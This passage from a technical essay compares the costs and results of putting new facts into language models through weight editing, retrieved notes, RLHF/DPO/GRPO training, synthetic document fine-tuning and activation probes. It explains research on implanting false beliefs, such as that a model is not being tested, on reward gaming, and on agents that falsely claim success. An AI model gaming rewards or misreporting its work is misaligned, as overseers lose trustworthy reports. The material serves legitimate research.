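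WISE copies the second MLP matrix of one layer and trains the copy on the edits. For each question, it measures how much the outputs of the two matrices differ. A large difference indicates that the question concerns an edited fact, and the model then uses the copy. In Llama-2-7B each matrix has 45 million weights, so running both adds about 0.7% to the compute per token. The copy doesn't grow with the number of facts, so they have to share a fixed space.

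| Method | Stored for each fact | What grows with the number of facts | Paid per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved note | A sentence and its vector | The store, and the risk of fetching the wrong note | A search, and reading extra tokens |
| GRACE | Key, value and radius | The codebook, and conflicts between neighbouring entries | Distances to the stored keys |
| SERAC | A sentence | The edits that the classifier has to check | The classifier, and sometimes a second model |
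| WISE | A share of the copied matrix | Crowding within the copy | One extra matrix multiplication per token |

### Models trained to follow their notes

A fact kept outside the weights has no effect if the model doesn't use it. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this might happen. It included two methods that skip the search and always receive the right fact. With ICE, which puts the fact into the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 74.8% of the zsRE edit prompts, so it failed on about a quarter of them even though the prompt contained the answer. With IKE, which adds worked examples of how to treat an edit, the score rose to 95.9%. The paper is an earlier version of the study by Ren and colleagues. Its four authors are among the later version's five, and many scores are identical,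 so the two count as one body of evidence.

With IKE, the model has to read those examples with every query. Learning to Edit (LTE), a method from 2024, avoids this by fine-tuning the model once on pairs of notes and questions. The model learns to answer from the note when it is relevant to the question, and otherwise to answer as it would have without the note. After training, a search component supplies the notes. LTE needs about nine hours of training. CoT2Edit, which trains the model to reason in writing from the edited fact to the answer, needs at most four.

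Once a model has had this training, adding another fact again takes no more than saving a sentence. Ren and colleagues timed AlphaEdit at 14.07 seconds per edit, or about 2,300 edits in nine hours, though the comparison is rough because the hardware differed. The training also changes the weights, so a developer who chooses LTE has to check once for each model that its other abilities are intact.

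### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit to test these options on real changes. They compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and had a language model turn each new or altered triple into a question. This produced 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight time intervals. Further questions test paraphrases, rewordings in the style of a pirate or a detective, related facts that did not change, and combinations of two facts. For example, to name the company that makes the product the podcast was named after, the model has to connect "podcast" to "iPod" and "iPod" to "Apple".

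They compared RAG and several weight editors with continued fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and ran ten passes over the questions of each interval. A variant then blends the result with the earlier weights after each interval, a step called merging. The scores for Llama-3-8B, averaged over the intervals, are in per cent:

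| | Updated facts | Paraphrases | Character styles | Two-fact questions | Related unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| RAG | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

RAG roughly doubled the time of a forward pass, while LoRA left it nearly unchanged. Plain LoRA did better than merging up to about 100,000 facts and worse beyond that.

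The weight editors did much worse. On Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT broke down within a few hundred updates. WISE did not break down, but its accuracy fell to the level of the unedited model within 10,000 updates.

RAG's 99.2% is less impressive than it looks because the test question is identical to the one in the store. The paraphrase and character scores better indicate how it would perform for real users. The starting scores are also suspiciously high. Llama-3-8B starts at 46.9%, although Thede and colleagues list 82% of the questions as unsolved by the models they studied. Either "unsolved" includes questions that only some of the models missed, or the accuracy scores include partial credit for partly correct answers, as they would under teacher forcing.

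WikiBigEdit's comparison also leaves out AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, and it applies MEMIT to a long sequence of updates, although MEMIT works far better on one large batch. The paper therefore provides good evidence against using the older editors for a steady stream of news, but little evidence about a developer who writes 10,000 facts into a fresh copy of the model once a month.

### Why repeated edits might damage a model

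Ren and colleagues propose a reason why weight edits should cause harm whatever the algorithm. They take n hidden states from one layer, subtract the mean, and use a singular value decomposition to find the principal directions, which are the independent directions along which hidden states vary. Direction k has a singular value σₖ, and a typical hidden state extends σₖ/√n along it. If an edit shifts the hidden state by cₖ in this direction, the relative change is

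Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Suppose n is 10,000 and an edit shifts the hidden state by 0.01 in each of two directions. If the first direction has σ = 100, the hidden state's component there typically has magnitude 1, so the shift is 1% of its usual size. If the second has σ = 0.1, the typical magnitude is 0.001, and the shift is ten times that.

The argument assumes that hidden states hardly vary in some directions, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. It also assumes that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect, and that the principal directions stay roughly the same from one edit to the next. If the shifts from T edits also all point the same way, the relative change grows in proportion to T. This is the worst case, since the change would grow only with the square root of T if the shifts had random signs.

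This derivation doesn't show that the model uses the weak directions for anything, and Ren and colleagues say they don't assume it does. To connect Rₖ with behaviour, they correlated it with test scores as edits accumulated. Larger changes went with lower efficacy for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but the correlation for AlphaEdit (−0.20) was not significant. The strong correlations are weak evidence that the changes lower efficacy, because anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with falling scores.

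Some of the measurements also look doubtful. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 194 and the smallest is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would be lost in rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. For one larger model, the tables give the same average Rₖ at layer 30 for ROME, MEMIT and WISE, although these methods change the weights differently. Part of the measured change may therefore not come from the edits. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis.

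### Comparison with a simple retrieval system

The experiments in the same study are more convincing than the theory. Ren and colleagues compared the editors with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a plain retrieval system. According to He and colleagues, SCR retrieves the stored facts closest to the question and prompts the model to pick the one that answers it, or to reply that none does. A second prompt then gives the model the question with the chosen fact, or the question alone if no fact fits.

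All methods received the zsRE facts one after another, more than a thousand in total. The models then answered freely, without teacher forcing, and another language model judged the answers. Besides the usual measures, the test includes portability, the score on questions that follow from the new fact, such as the reverse relation. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

| | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Portability |
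|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME, MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

WISE's low score probably has little to do with the number of facts, since it scored only 3% after a single edit to Llama-3.1. It scored 31.4% with single edits on Llama-2-13B, so its settings may not suit Llama-3.1.

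The gap is largest in portability. When the new fact is in the prompt, the model can reason from it as it can from any other text. After an AlphaEdit edit, the model can usually complete the edited sentence but seldom draws conclusions from it.

Storing facts as text also has an advantage when the new information is more than a single subject-relation-object triple. In a test on whole events, Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to break each event into triples for the editors, while SCR stored the original description. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR scored 53.0% on portability and AlphaEdit scored 14.2%.

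In another experiment, Ren and colleagues gave edited models the same retrieved notes as the unedited one. With these notes, the AlphaEdit model scored 26.8% for portability after the full zsRE sequence, while the unedited model scored 46.4%. Besides changing facts, the edits had made the model worse at using the text it was given.

After 100 AlphaEdit edits, a reasoning model averaged 53.1% on five sets of maths problems, almost the same as the 53.5% before editing. This goes against the paper's general conclusion that weight edits consistently degrade core abilities, although ROME brought the average to zero. The AlphaEdit result doesn't contradict the heavy losses that Kwon and colleagues found with the same method, because those came after thousands of edits.

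SCR leaves the model's weights intact, yet only 46% of its answers to unrelated questions matched the original model's word for word. For AlphaEdit, the figure was only 1.3%. Some of SCR's differences may be harmless changes of wording, but keeping the weights intact does not guarantee that answers stay the same, because the search can insert a note where none belongs.

### When an edit pays for itself

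Counting operations gives a rough estimate of how many queries it takes for a note in the prompt to use as much computation as an edit. For a model with P = 7 billion parameters, an edit that needs 25 rounds of gradient descent over 100 tokens takes 1.05 × 10¹⁴ operations, at 6P operations per token. A 100-token note adds 200P operations, or 1.4 × 10¹², to each query. The two totals are equal after 75 queries.

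The 25 rounds match MEMIT's setting for GPT-J, but the other figures are less certain. Searching for a value takes 4P operations per token, not 6P, which lowers the break-even from 75 queries to 50. Using the 270 tokens per round of ROME's search raises it to 135. The break-even is therefore better stated as a range of 50 to 135 queries.

This figure is for one fact. With N facts, the developer must make N edits, while each query still carries only one note. At 75 queries per fact, a thousand facts need 75,000 queries to break even. A busy public service may reach that within hours, but an internal tool with a hundred queries a day would take about two years. If the system attaches its closest note to every query, all queries count toward the total, whether or not they concern an edited fact.

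The sum leaves out the setup for the edit, the search for notes, failed edits, and the human time needed to check for damage. For five layers of Llama-2-7B, the full covariance sample used in setup takes as much compute as reading the note 2.2 million times, and the smaller sample takes as much as reading it about 5,500 times. A developer with only twenty facts could avoid the search by putting them all in a fixed opening text. The serving software can store the computation for that text and reuse it.

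Measured times lead to a different result. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per query afterward. SCR took almost no time to add a fact, but 1.67 seconds per query with 100 stored facts and 1.75 with 1,000. At these speeds, AlphaEdit's total time matches SCR's after 15 to 17 queries per fact. SCR's queries take about twice as long because it calls the model twice, once to choose a fact and once to answer. A system that attached the best-matching fact without the first call would be faster, but would attach irrelevant facts more often.

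Fine-tuning with LoRA takes far less compute per fact than MEMIT. In WikiBigEdit, a question and its answer averaged under 14 tokens, so ten passes came to about 136 training tokens per fact. At 4P operations per token, that is less compute than reading a 100-token note three times. But LoRA with merging got only about 65% of the updated facts right, compared with 99% for RAG.

### The reply of the weight editors

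For supporters of weight editing, the most obvious objection to notes is latency. Both studies found that retrieval about doubles the response time. Users face this delay with every question, whereas an edit can run overnight. Faster editors also weaken the claim that edits take a lot of compute. RLEdit takes 0.17 seconds per edit, less than SCR adds to a single query, although the hardware differed and the figure excludes the time spent training the hypernetwork.

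Context length is another limit. The facts in WikiBigEdit total 6.9 million tokens, far too many to put into every prompt, so the system has to select which facts to include. Fetching more notes lowers the risk of missing the right one, but Thede and colleagues found that a forward pass with 100 notes took three times as long as one with a single note.

Selecting facts also causes errors, which increase with the number of facts stored. SCR answered 97% of edit prompts correctly with 10 stored facts, 95% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. In WikiBigEdit, paraphrase scores for older facts declined as newer entries filled the store. Questions that combine two facts are harder still. The question about the podcast doesn't mention the iPod, so its wording doesn't resemble the stored fact about who makes the iPod. RAG found both facts in only 10% of such cases, and even then the models seldom combined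 them.

These objections are sound, but the weight editors did worse on most of these points in the same tests. AlphaEdit's score on edit prompts also fell as facts accumulated, from 83% after one edit to 69% at the end, and its portability was far below SCR's throughout. The weight editors' only clear advantage is speed at query time.

Finally, a note may contradict what the model learned in training. ICE failed on a quarter of prompts, perhaps partly because of such conflicts, but the scores can't separate these failures from those caused by poorly worded prompts. Weight edits have the same problem because they leave much of the old knowledge in place. Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", then called this wrong and ended with Clovis I.

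## The case for training facts in, with human feedback or new documents

Further training can use fine-tuning on new text, reinforcement learning, or both. It can change how a model answers thousands of prompts, including ones its developer never wrote, while edits and notes deal with facts one by one. Supporters of this approach also argue that a model can reason better with a fact it learned from many varied texts than with one inserted by an edit.

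### Fine-tuning and editing on the same facts

Fine-tuning isn't necessarily slower than editing. In *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*, Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) collected facts that had changed since the start of 2022, such as who runs a company or coaches a team. They used several methods to put 1,388 of these changes into LLaMA-7B and recorded the GPU time.

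| Method | GPU time (seconds) | Seconds per fact | Generalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6,540 | 4.7 | 38.8 |
| MEMIT | 8,147 | 5.9 | 71.8 |
| LoRA on the MLP layers | 1,389 | 1.0 | 97.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,604 | 4.0 | 98.9 |

Ge and colleagues report an efficacy of 98.8% for LoRA and 84.7% for MEMIT. On questions about facts that don't change with time, LoRA scored 55.7% and full fine-tuning scored 45.3%. They give no such score for ROME or MEMIT, so we can't tell from their results whether training or editing did less damage.

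The 1,388 facts cover only seven relations, which probably made them easier to learn together. LoRA did much worse on the half-million mixed facts of WikiBigEdit.

### How RLHF works and what each stage costs

RLHF usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions. It has three stages.

1. **Preference labels.** The model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and people mark the better one.
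2. **Reward model.** Training on these choices lowers −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the other. If the scores are 2 and 1, the reward model gives the human choice a probability of σ(1), or 73%, and training pushes the scores further apart.
3. **Policy optimisation.** The language model, now called the policy, writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average of

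r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy tends to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

People work mainly in the first stage, and judging facts takes them a long time. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model. Checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or $3.96 each.

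PPO typically runs four networks: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and a critic, which predicts the reward and so makes the updates less noisy. If each has P parameters, running one takes 2P operations per token and training one takes 6P. Generating each token with the policy therefore takes 2P, running the other three networks on it takes 6P, and training the policy and the critic takes 12P, for a total of about 20P.

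Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons between answers of 200 tokens, has fact-checkers examine every answer, and then runs PPO on 100,000 new answers.

| Stage | Human work | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 3,000 hours, about $79,000 | 4 million | 8 million × P |
| Reward model | None | 4 million | 24 million × P |
| Policy optimisation | None | 20 million | 400 million × P |

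For a model with 7 billion parameters, the three stages take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is 35 hours on one A6000 at the speed estimated earlier, although generating answers token by token is usually much slower. If the labels are about facts, human work therefore costs far more than computation. Labels about tone or helpfulness take less time because the annotator only has to read both answers.

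Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The objective in stage 3 has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for r expresses the difference between two rewards in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Substituting it into the loss of stage 2 gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs:

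−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

DPO takes about 8P operations per token, 6P to train the policy and 2P to run the starting model. With the same human work, one pass over the 10,000 pairs in the example takes 32 million × P operations, compared with 424 million × P for the reward model and PPO together.

### Why RLHF has no price per fact

RLHF has no obvious value for m, the cost per fact, because the reward scores a whole answer. A biography from the fine-tuned Llama-2 model of Tian and colleagues contained about 17 claims, of which five were wrong. When an annotator prefers one such biography to another, training raises the probability of everything in it, including the errors. The label doesn't identify which claim decided the annotator's choice or refer to anything stored in the weights.

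The developer can't get a reliable cost per fact by dividing the total bill by the number of corrected facts. Training also changes answers about subjects that never appeared in the prompts, so the number of corrections found depends on how many subjects someone tests.

Reinforcement learning is also poorly suited to adding a fact that the model almost never outputs. Suppose a model outputs "Kuala Lumpur" 98% of the time and "Singapore" 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for Singapore and 0 for anything else. With β = 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of Singapore against Kuala Lumpur by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which would make Singapore about 22 times as likely as Kuala Lumpur. But the model first has to output "Singapore" and receive the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm without a critic, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each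 reward with the group's average. If it samples eight answers, the chance that at least one is "Singapore" is 0.8%. In 99.2% of groups, all eight rewards are zero, so no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result in *EtCon* that fits this calculation. They applied GRPO to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewarding it for giving the new zsRE answers, and efficacy rose only from 2.8% to 5.2%.

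### Automatic rewards for factual answers

Reinforcement learning works better when the model already knows the facts but doesn't state them reliably. Tian and colleagues showed this in 2023 with models of 7 billion parameters, using a program instead of human annotators. The model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against Wikipedia. Each biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. Ten biographies per person give 45 pairs, or 13,320 for all 296 people before ties are removed. Tian and colleagues then used DPO to train the model on the remaining pairs.

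Human fact-checkers would have cost about $11,700 for the same 2,960 biographies. That is only 88 cents per pair, because each checked biography appears in nine pairs.

The test used 59 people who did not appear in training, so it measures the effect on facts outside the training prompts. Tian and colleagues ran a second experiment on medical questions, with 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing. For Llama-2, the shares of wrong claims were as follows, in per cent:

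| | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 29.9 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat (trained with RLHF) | 25.2 | 36.4 |
| DPO with Wikipedia checks | 10.5 | 21.7 |
| DPO with the model's own confidence | 15.4 | 29.6 |

The Wikipedia checks lowered the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical answers compared with Llama-2-Chat. The biographies also contained an average of 17.1 correct facts, compared with 12.2 for the fine-tuned model.

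General RLHF seems to have helped little with the medical facts. The evidence is weak because Llama-2-Chat and the fine-tuned model also differ in their other training.

The last row in the table helps explain the improvement. For this variant, a program turned each claim into a question and had a language model answer it 20 times. The share of the most common answer served as the claim's score, so no outside source supplied any facts. The error rate on unseen people still fell by about half. Training apparently taught the model to prefer claims it was more certain of. This method can't add new facts, such as last week's election result, and it slightly reduced the number of correct facts per biography.

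A checker based on Wikipedia produced the training scores and a similar one did the testing, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore hired people to check answers from a Llama-1 model. These reviewers found that accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, so most of the improvement was real.

### Checking answers during training

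DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, but online reinforcement learning scores new answers that the model generates during training, so the checker must be fast. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, an existing checker that extracts claims from an answer and verifies them by web search. They cut its time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

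They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason in writing before it answers. A language model generated 7,000 fact-seeking questions, of which 3,000 served for initial fine-tuning and 4,000 for GRPO. The reward for a well-formed answer was

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if the answer is better than the original model's, otherwise 0]

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that the checker found support for. The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance.

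The relevance term was necessary. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. With the first two terms alone, 74.5% of claims were correct, the highest share of all, but a judge preferred the answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time.

The main model used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. Averaged over six sets of questions, the share of wrong claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the number of correct claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. DPO was nearly as accurate, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

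GRPO used 32 H100 GPUs for training, 8 for writing answers and 32 for the checker, so the checker took up 44% of the GPUs. If it handled only one answer at a time, each answer would take at most 160 GPU-seconds, or roughly 11 cents at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, plus search fees. Chen and colleagues put human checking at about $4 per answer, which they considered too expensive even for a final validation. One pass of training, with four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, produces 16,000 answers. Checking them all would cost about $64,000 with human checkers, or less than $1,800 in GPU time plus search fees.

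Other methods avoid searching the web during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question in advance and scores claims with a trained truthfulness model. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks each sentence of the reasoning against given evidence, so the model being trained gets feedback on its reasoning steps as well as its final answer.

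### Rewards read from the model's activations

A probe can replace most of the checking. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. Two of the probes find doubtful claims in an answer. The model being trained then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim, and two more probes score what it writes. A model trained against a probe might learn to produce activations that get high scores for bad text. To make this harder, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text.

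Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The comparison covers only the rewards, so it leaves out the set-up cost of Gemini's labels for training the probes. That cost is worth paying if the training run is long enough.

The resulting system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of this reduction depends on extra work at every query. The 58 percentage points break down as follows:

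- 10 points come from the trained policy, which makes fewer false claims even without probes.
- 13 points come from retracting or correcting claims that the probes flag.
- 35 points come from inserting these corrections into the answer while the model is still writing, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.

To get the full reduction, the system writes 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose the best, which adds compute at query time. Even without training, attaching the probes to the model and inserting its own corrections gave a reduction of roughly 31%. The permanent change in the weights gives only the 10% reduction, although the trained policy achieved it without making fewer claims.

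### Thousands of documents for one fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which researchers at Anthropic developed in 2025, implants a chosen fact through text. Its main use so far is in safety research, where a tester may want a model to believe something false, for instance that nobody is testing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how firmly models hold such facts. Their version works in four steps:

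1. They describe in several paragraphs a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model plans different kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then writes and revises 40,000 of them.
3. They add 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a marker before each synthetic document. Without these measures, the trained model brings up the fact in unrelated conversations.
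4. They fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture with LoRA.

Assuming an average of 500 tokens each, the 80,000 documents contain 40 million tokens. At 4P operations per token, training on them takes 160 million × P operations for a single fact. This is about ten thousand times the compute of a single edit, not counting the work of writing the documents. The model could read a 100-token note 800,000 times with the compute used for this training.

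A model trained with SDF can use a fact as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the models tasks that never mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained with SDF usually acted on the false fact. So did models given a persuasive system prompt, which they had chosen as the best of 20. AlphaEdit largely failed, but it was given a description split into single sentences, which is harder to implant than the one-line facts it was designed for.

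Slocum and colleagues challenged the prompted and SDF models in two ways. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the fact over four turns. The prompted models often gave the fact up, while the SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince the other side.

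SDF worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Fine-tuning on many kinds of document generalised better than fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description.

This firmness has mixed value for ordinary updates. A first-principles argument is less likely to undermine a true fact, so a developer may not need a model that withstands one. If the fact changes again, a model that argues for the old version could be harder to correct.

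### One training run for many facts

SDF needs a new corpus and a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to replace these repeated runs with a single one. They generated 200 to 500 documents for each of about 10,000 false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on all of them. Each document followed a tag that contained its fact. The model was supposed to learn to treat any fact in the tag as its own knowledge. A developer can then add a new fact by writing it into the tag in the system prompt, with no further training.

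This moves the work from m to S. The complete corpus has 2 to 5 million documents. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact to train ordinary SDF models for comparison, so the complete corpus is as large as the corpora for 200 to 500 separate facts. Beyond that number, the single run needs fewer documents, but every query must include the tag.

On simple questions, the original model acted on a fact it had never trained on, without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt, 9% of the time. This rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, so the first 100 facts brought most of the gain. At the same number of documents per fact, training on 100 facts takes only as much text as two to five ordinary SDF runs.

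The 9% understates how well a plain note in the prompt works. When the original model went along with a fact in the tag, it nearly always named the prompt as its source, which counts as a failure under this measure. A safety tester has reason to score it that way, but a company updating its product facts may even prefer an answer that names its source.

The model also gave up the new beliefs more often than those from ordinary SDF when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Sutradhar and Roger added a round of GRPO that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the tag. The model then held the beliefs better under such pressure, but still not as well as with ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger trust the scores after GRPO less because the reward was almost the same as the measure of success.

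The single run did have milder side effects. Ordinary SDF made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability. Neither kind of training noticeably changed scores on three general benchmarks.

### Editing first, then reinforcing

EtCon first edits the language model to make the new answer more likely, then trains the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. RLEdit instead uses a reward to train a hypernetwork.

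In that first stage, the model writes out a chain of reasoning for each question, and a program replaces the final answer with the new one. Fine-tuning then changes the second MLP matrix in each of five layers. It stops raising a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.6 times its value before the edit. This cap limits both the damage to other abilities and the effect of the edit. After this stage, efficacy on CounterFact was only 3.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a test where the model gave free-form answers and a language model judged them.

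In the second stage, the model writes eight answers to each question and GRPO raises the probability of the better ones. Efficacy then rose to 67.1% and generalisation to 53.4%. The first stage seems to make the new answer just frequent enough for reinforcement learning to find it. The second stage also helped other methods, such as AlphaEdit, whose efficacy on zsRE rose from 18.7% to 50.4%.

The reward weights the correct answer at 0.7, the absence of extra material at 0.15, consistency between the reasoning and the answer at 0.1, and the right format at 0.05. Li and colleagues found that the smaller terms prevent cheating. In one case the new fact made the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United States, and the model answered "United States of America, Portugal", naming both the new country and the old one. Removing the term against extra material reduced generalisation from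 53.4% to 22.4%.

There is only modest evidence that this training lets models reason with the facts. On questions that combine an edited fact with one other fact, EtCon scored 24.2% and AlphaEdit 13.9%. The unedited model answered 69.1% of the original versions of these questions correctly.

Li and colleagues timed the first stage on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over 100 edits, made one after another:

| Method | Seconds per edit |
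|---|---|
| FT-M (plain fine-tuning) | 0.61 |
| WISE | 2.68 |
| GRACE | 3.02 |
| EtCon, first stage only | 6.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.39 |
| MEMIT | 7.78 |

The second stage ran for 15 steps, which took about an hour in a set-up with eight H800 GPUs. By then the reward had nearly stopped rising, but the listed settings give 100 steps for a complete run, or about 6.7 hours at the same speed. How much this adds to each edit depends on how many edits share the run:

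| Edits sharing the run | Seconds per edit, 15 steps | Seconds per edit, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 36 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 24 |

The experiments used 1,000 facts from each benchmark, so the one-hour run most likely took 3.6 seconds per edit. The batch size supports this, since 15 steps of 256 questions each amount to nearly four passes over 1,000 facts. The second stage took 29 GPU-seconds per edit across all eight GPUs for 15 steps, and would take 192 for 100 steps. If the first stage ran on a single GPU, its 6.01 seconds make up 17% of the GPU time in the 15-step run and 3% in the 100-step run.

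A developer with one urgent correction has to spend the whole hour on it. Saving up corrections for a weekly run would reduce the time per edit, but until the run, efficacy on the new facts would stay at 3.3%, and the developer would need to put the corrections in the prompt.

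## The case for reading facts with probes

Unlike edits, notes and further training, a probe scores a model's answers without changing them, which helps when nobody knows in advance which facts are wrong. Each reading takes little computation because the probe reuses hidden states the model has already computed. If a developer can train one probe to separate true statements from false ones, that probe can score a million statements without any new labels. In the cost equation, m is then close to zero and r is between a few thousand and a few million operations.

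### One probe for many facts, or one probe per fact

How close m comes to zero depends on what the developer wants to detect. A probe that judges whether a statement is true can in principle cover every fact, because "false" means the same thing for a capital city as for a date of birth. One probe can also estimate how much a model knows about an entity, such as a person or a town. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe on the hidden states at an entity's name. The probe predicts, before the model generates any text, what share of questions about that entity the model would answer correctly.

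Each new fact or topic to be detected needs its own labelled examples, because a probe that recognises statements about the capital of Malaysia is no use for the capital of Peru. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes for a single broad topic, conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They expect that choosing topics in advance and collecting data for each would take substantial effort.

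Linear probes take little compute to run. For a text of 1,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, averaging the hidden states and applying 1,000 probes takes about 12 million operations. A model with 8 billion parameters uses over a thousand times as many to process one token. But at 100 labelled examples per probe, the developer would need 100,000 labels. If the fact always appears in the same words, the developer can find it without any labels by searching the output for those words, such as "Singapore".

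### Training a probe, step by step

The work starts with labelled messages, which McKenzie and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. They had it invent situations and then write messages that users might send in them, because when they asked for messages directly, particular words gave away the label in too many of them. GPT-4o also rated each message from 1 to 10, and they dropped messages with middle scores (4 to 7) and those it rated with low confidence. Generating the whole set took about three hours.

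Some labels have to come from people. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, wanted to detect agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) that report success after failing. They set up tasks that could not succeed as instructed and read the final reports by hand. Of 3,210 usable attempts by three models, including successful runs, 940 ended in a false claim of success. A developer has to collect such labels again for each new model because they describe one model's behaviour, whereas a label on "Kuala Lumpur is the capital of Malaysia" stays valid for any model.

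Before training a probe, the developer splits the examples into training and test sets. Guan and colleagues kept all answers to the same prompt in the same set. A developer probing for facts would likewise keep all statements about one subject in the same set, since the probe could otherwise score well by recognising the subject.

Next, a program runs the labelled texts through the model and saves the hidden states. This step takes nearly all the computation. Running 20,000 texts of 1,000 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or almost four hours on one A6000 at the speed estimated earlier. McKenzie and colleagues used two H100 GPUs to extract activations from Llama-3.3-70B. Their datasets and saved activations filled 414 GB, which cost less than $10 a month to store.

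The developer then has to choose a layer. They can save the hidden states of several layers in one pass through the model, so comparing layers adds storage and fitting time but no further passes. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on different layers and tested them on examples held back from training. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly, and they used layer 31. The developer can choose from test scores alone, without causal tracing, which looks for the place where a model recalls a fact.

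The probe itself is a short formula. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write the usual linear probe in this form:

s = b + w·z, with z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L)/L

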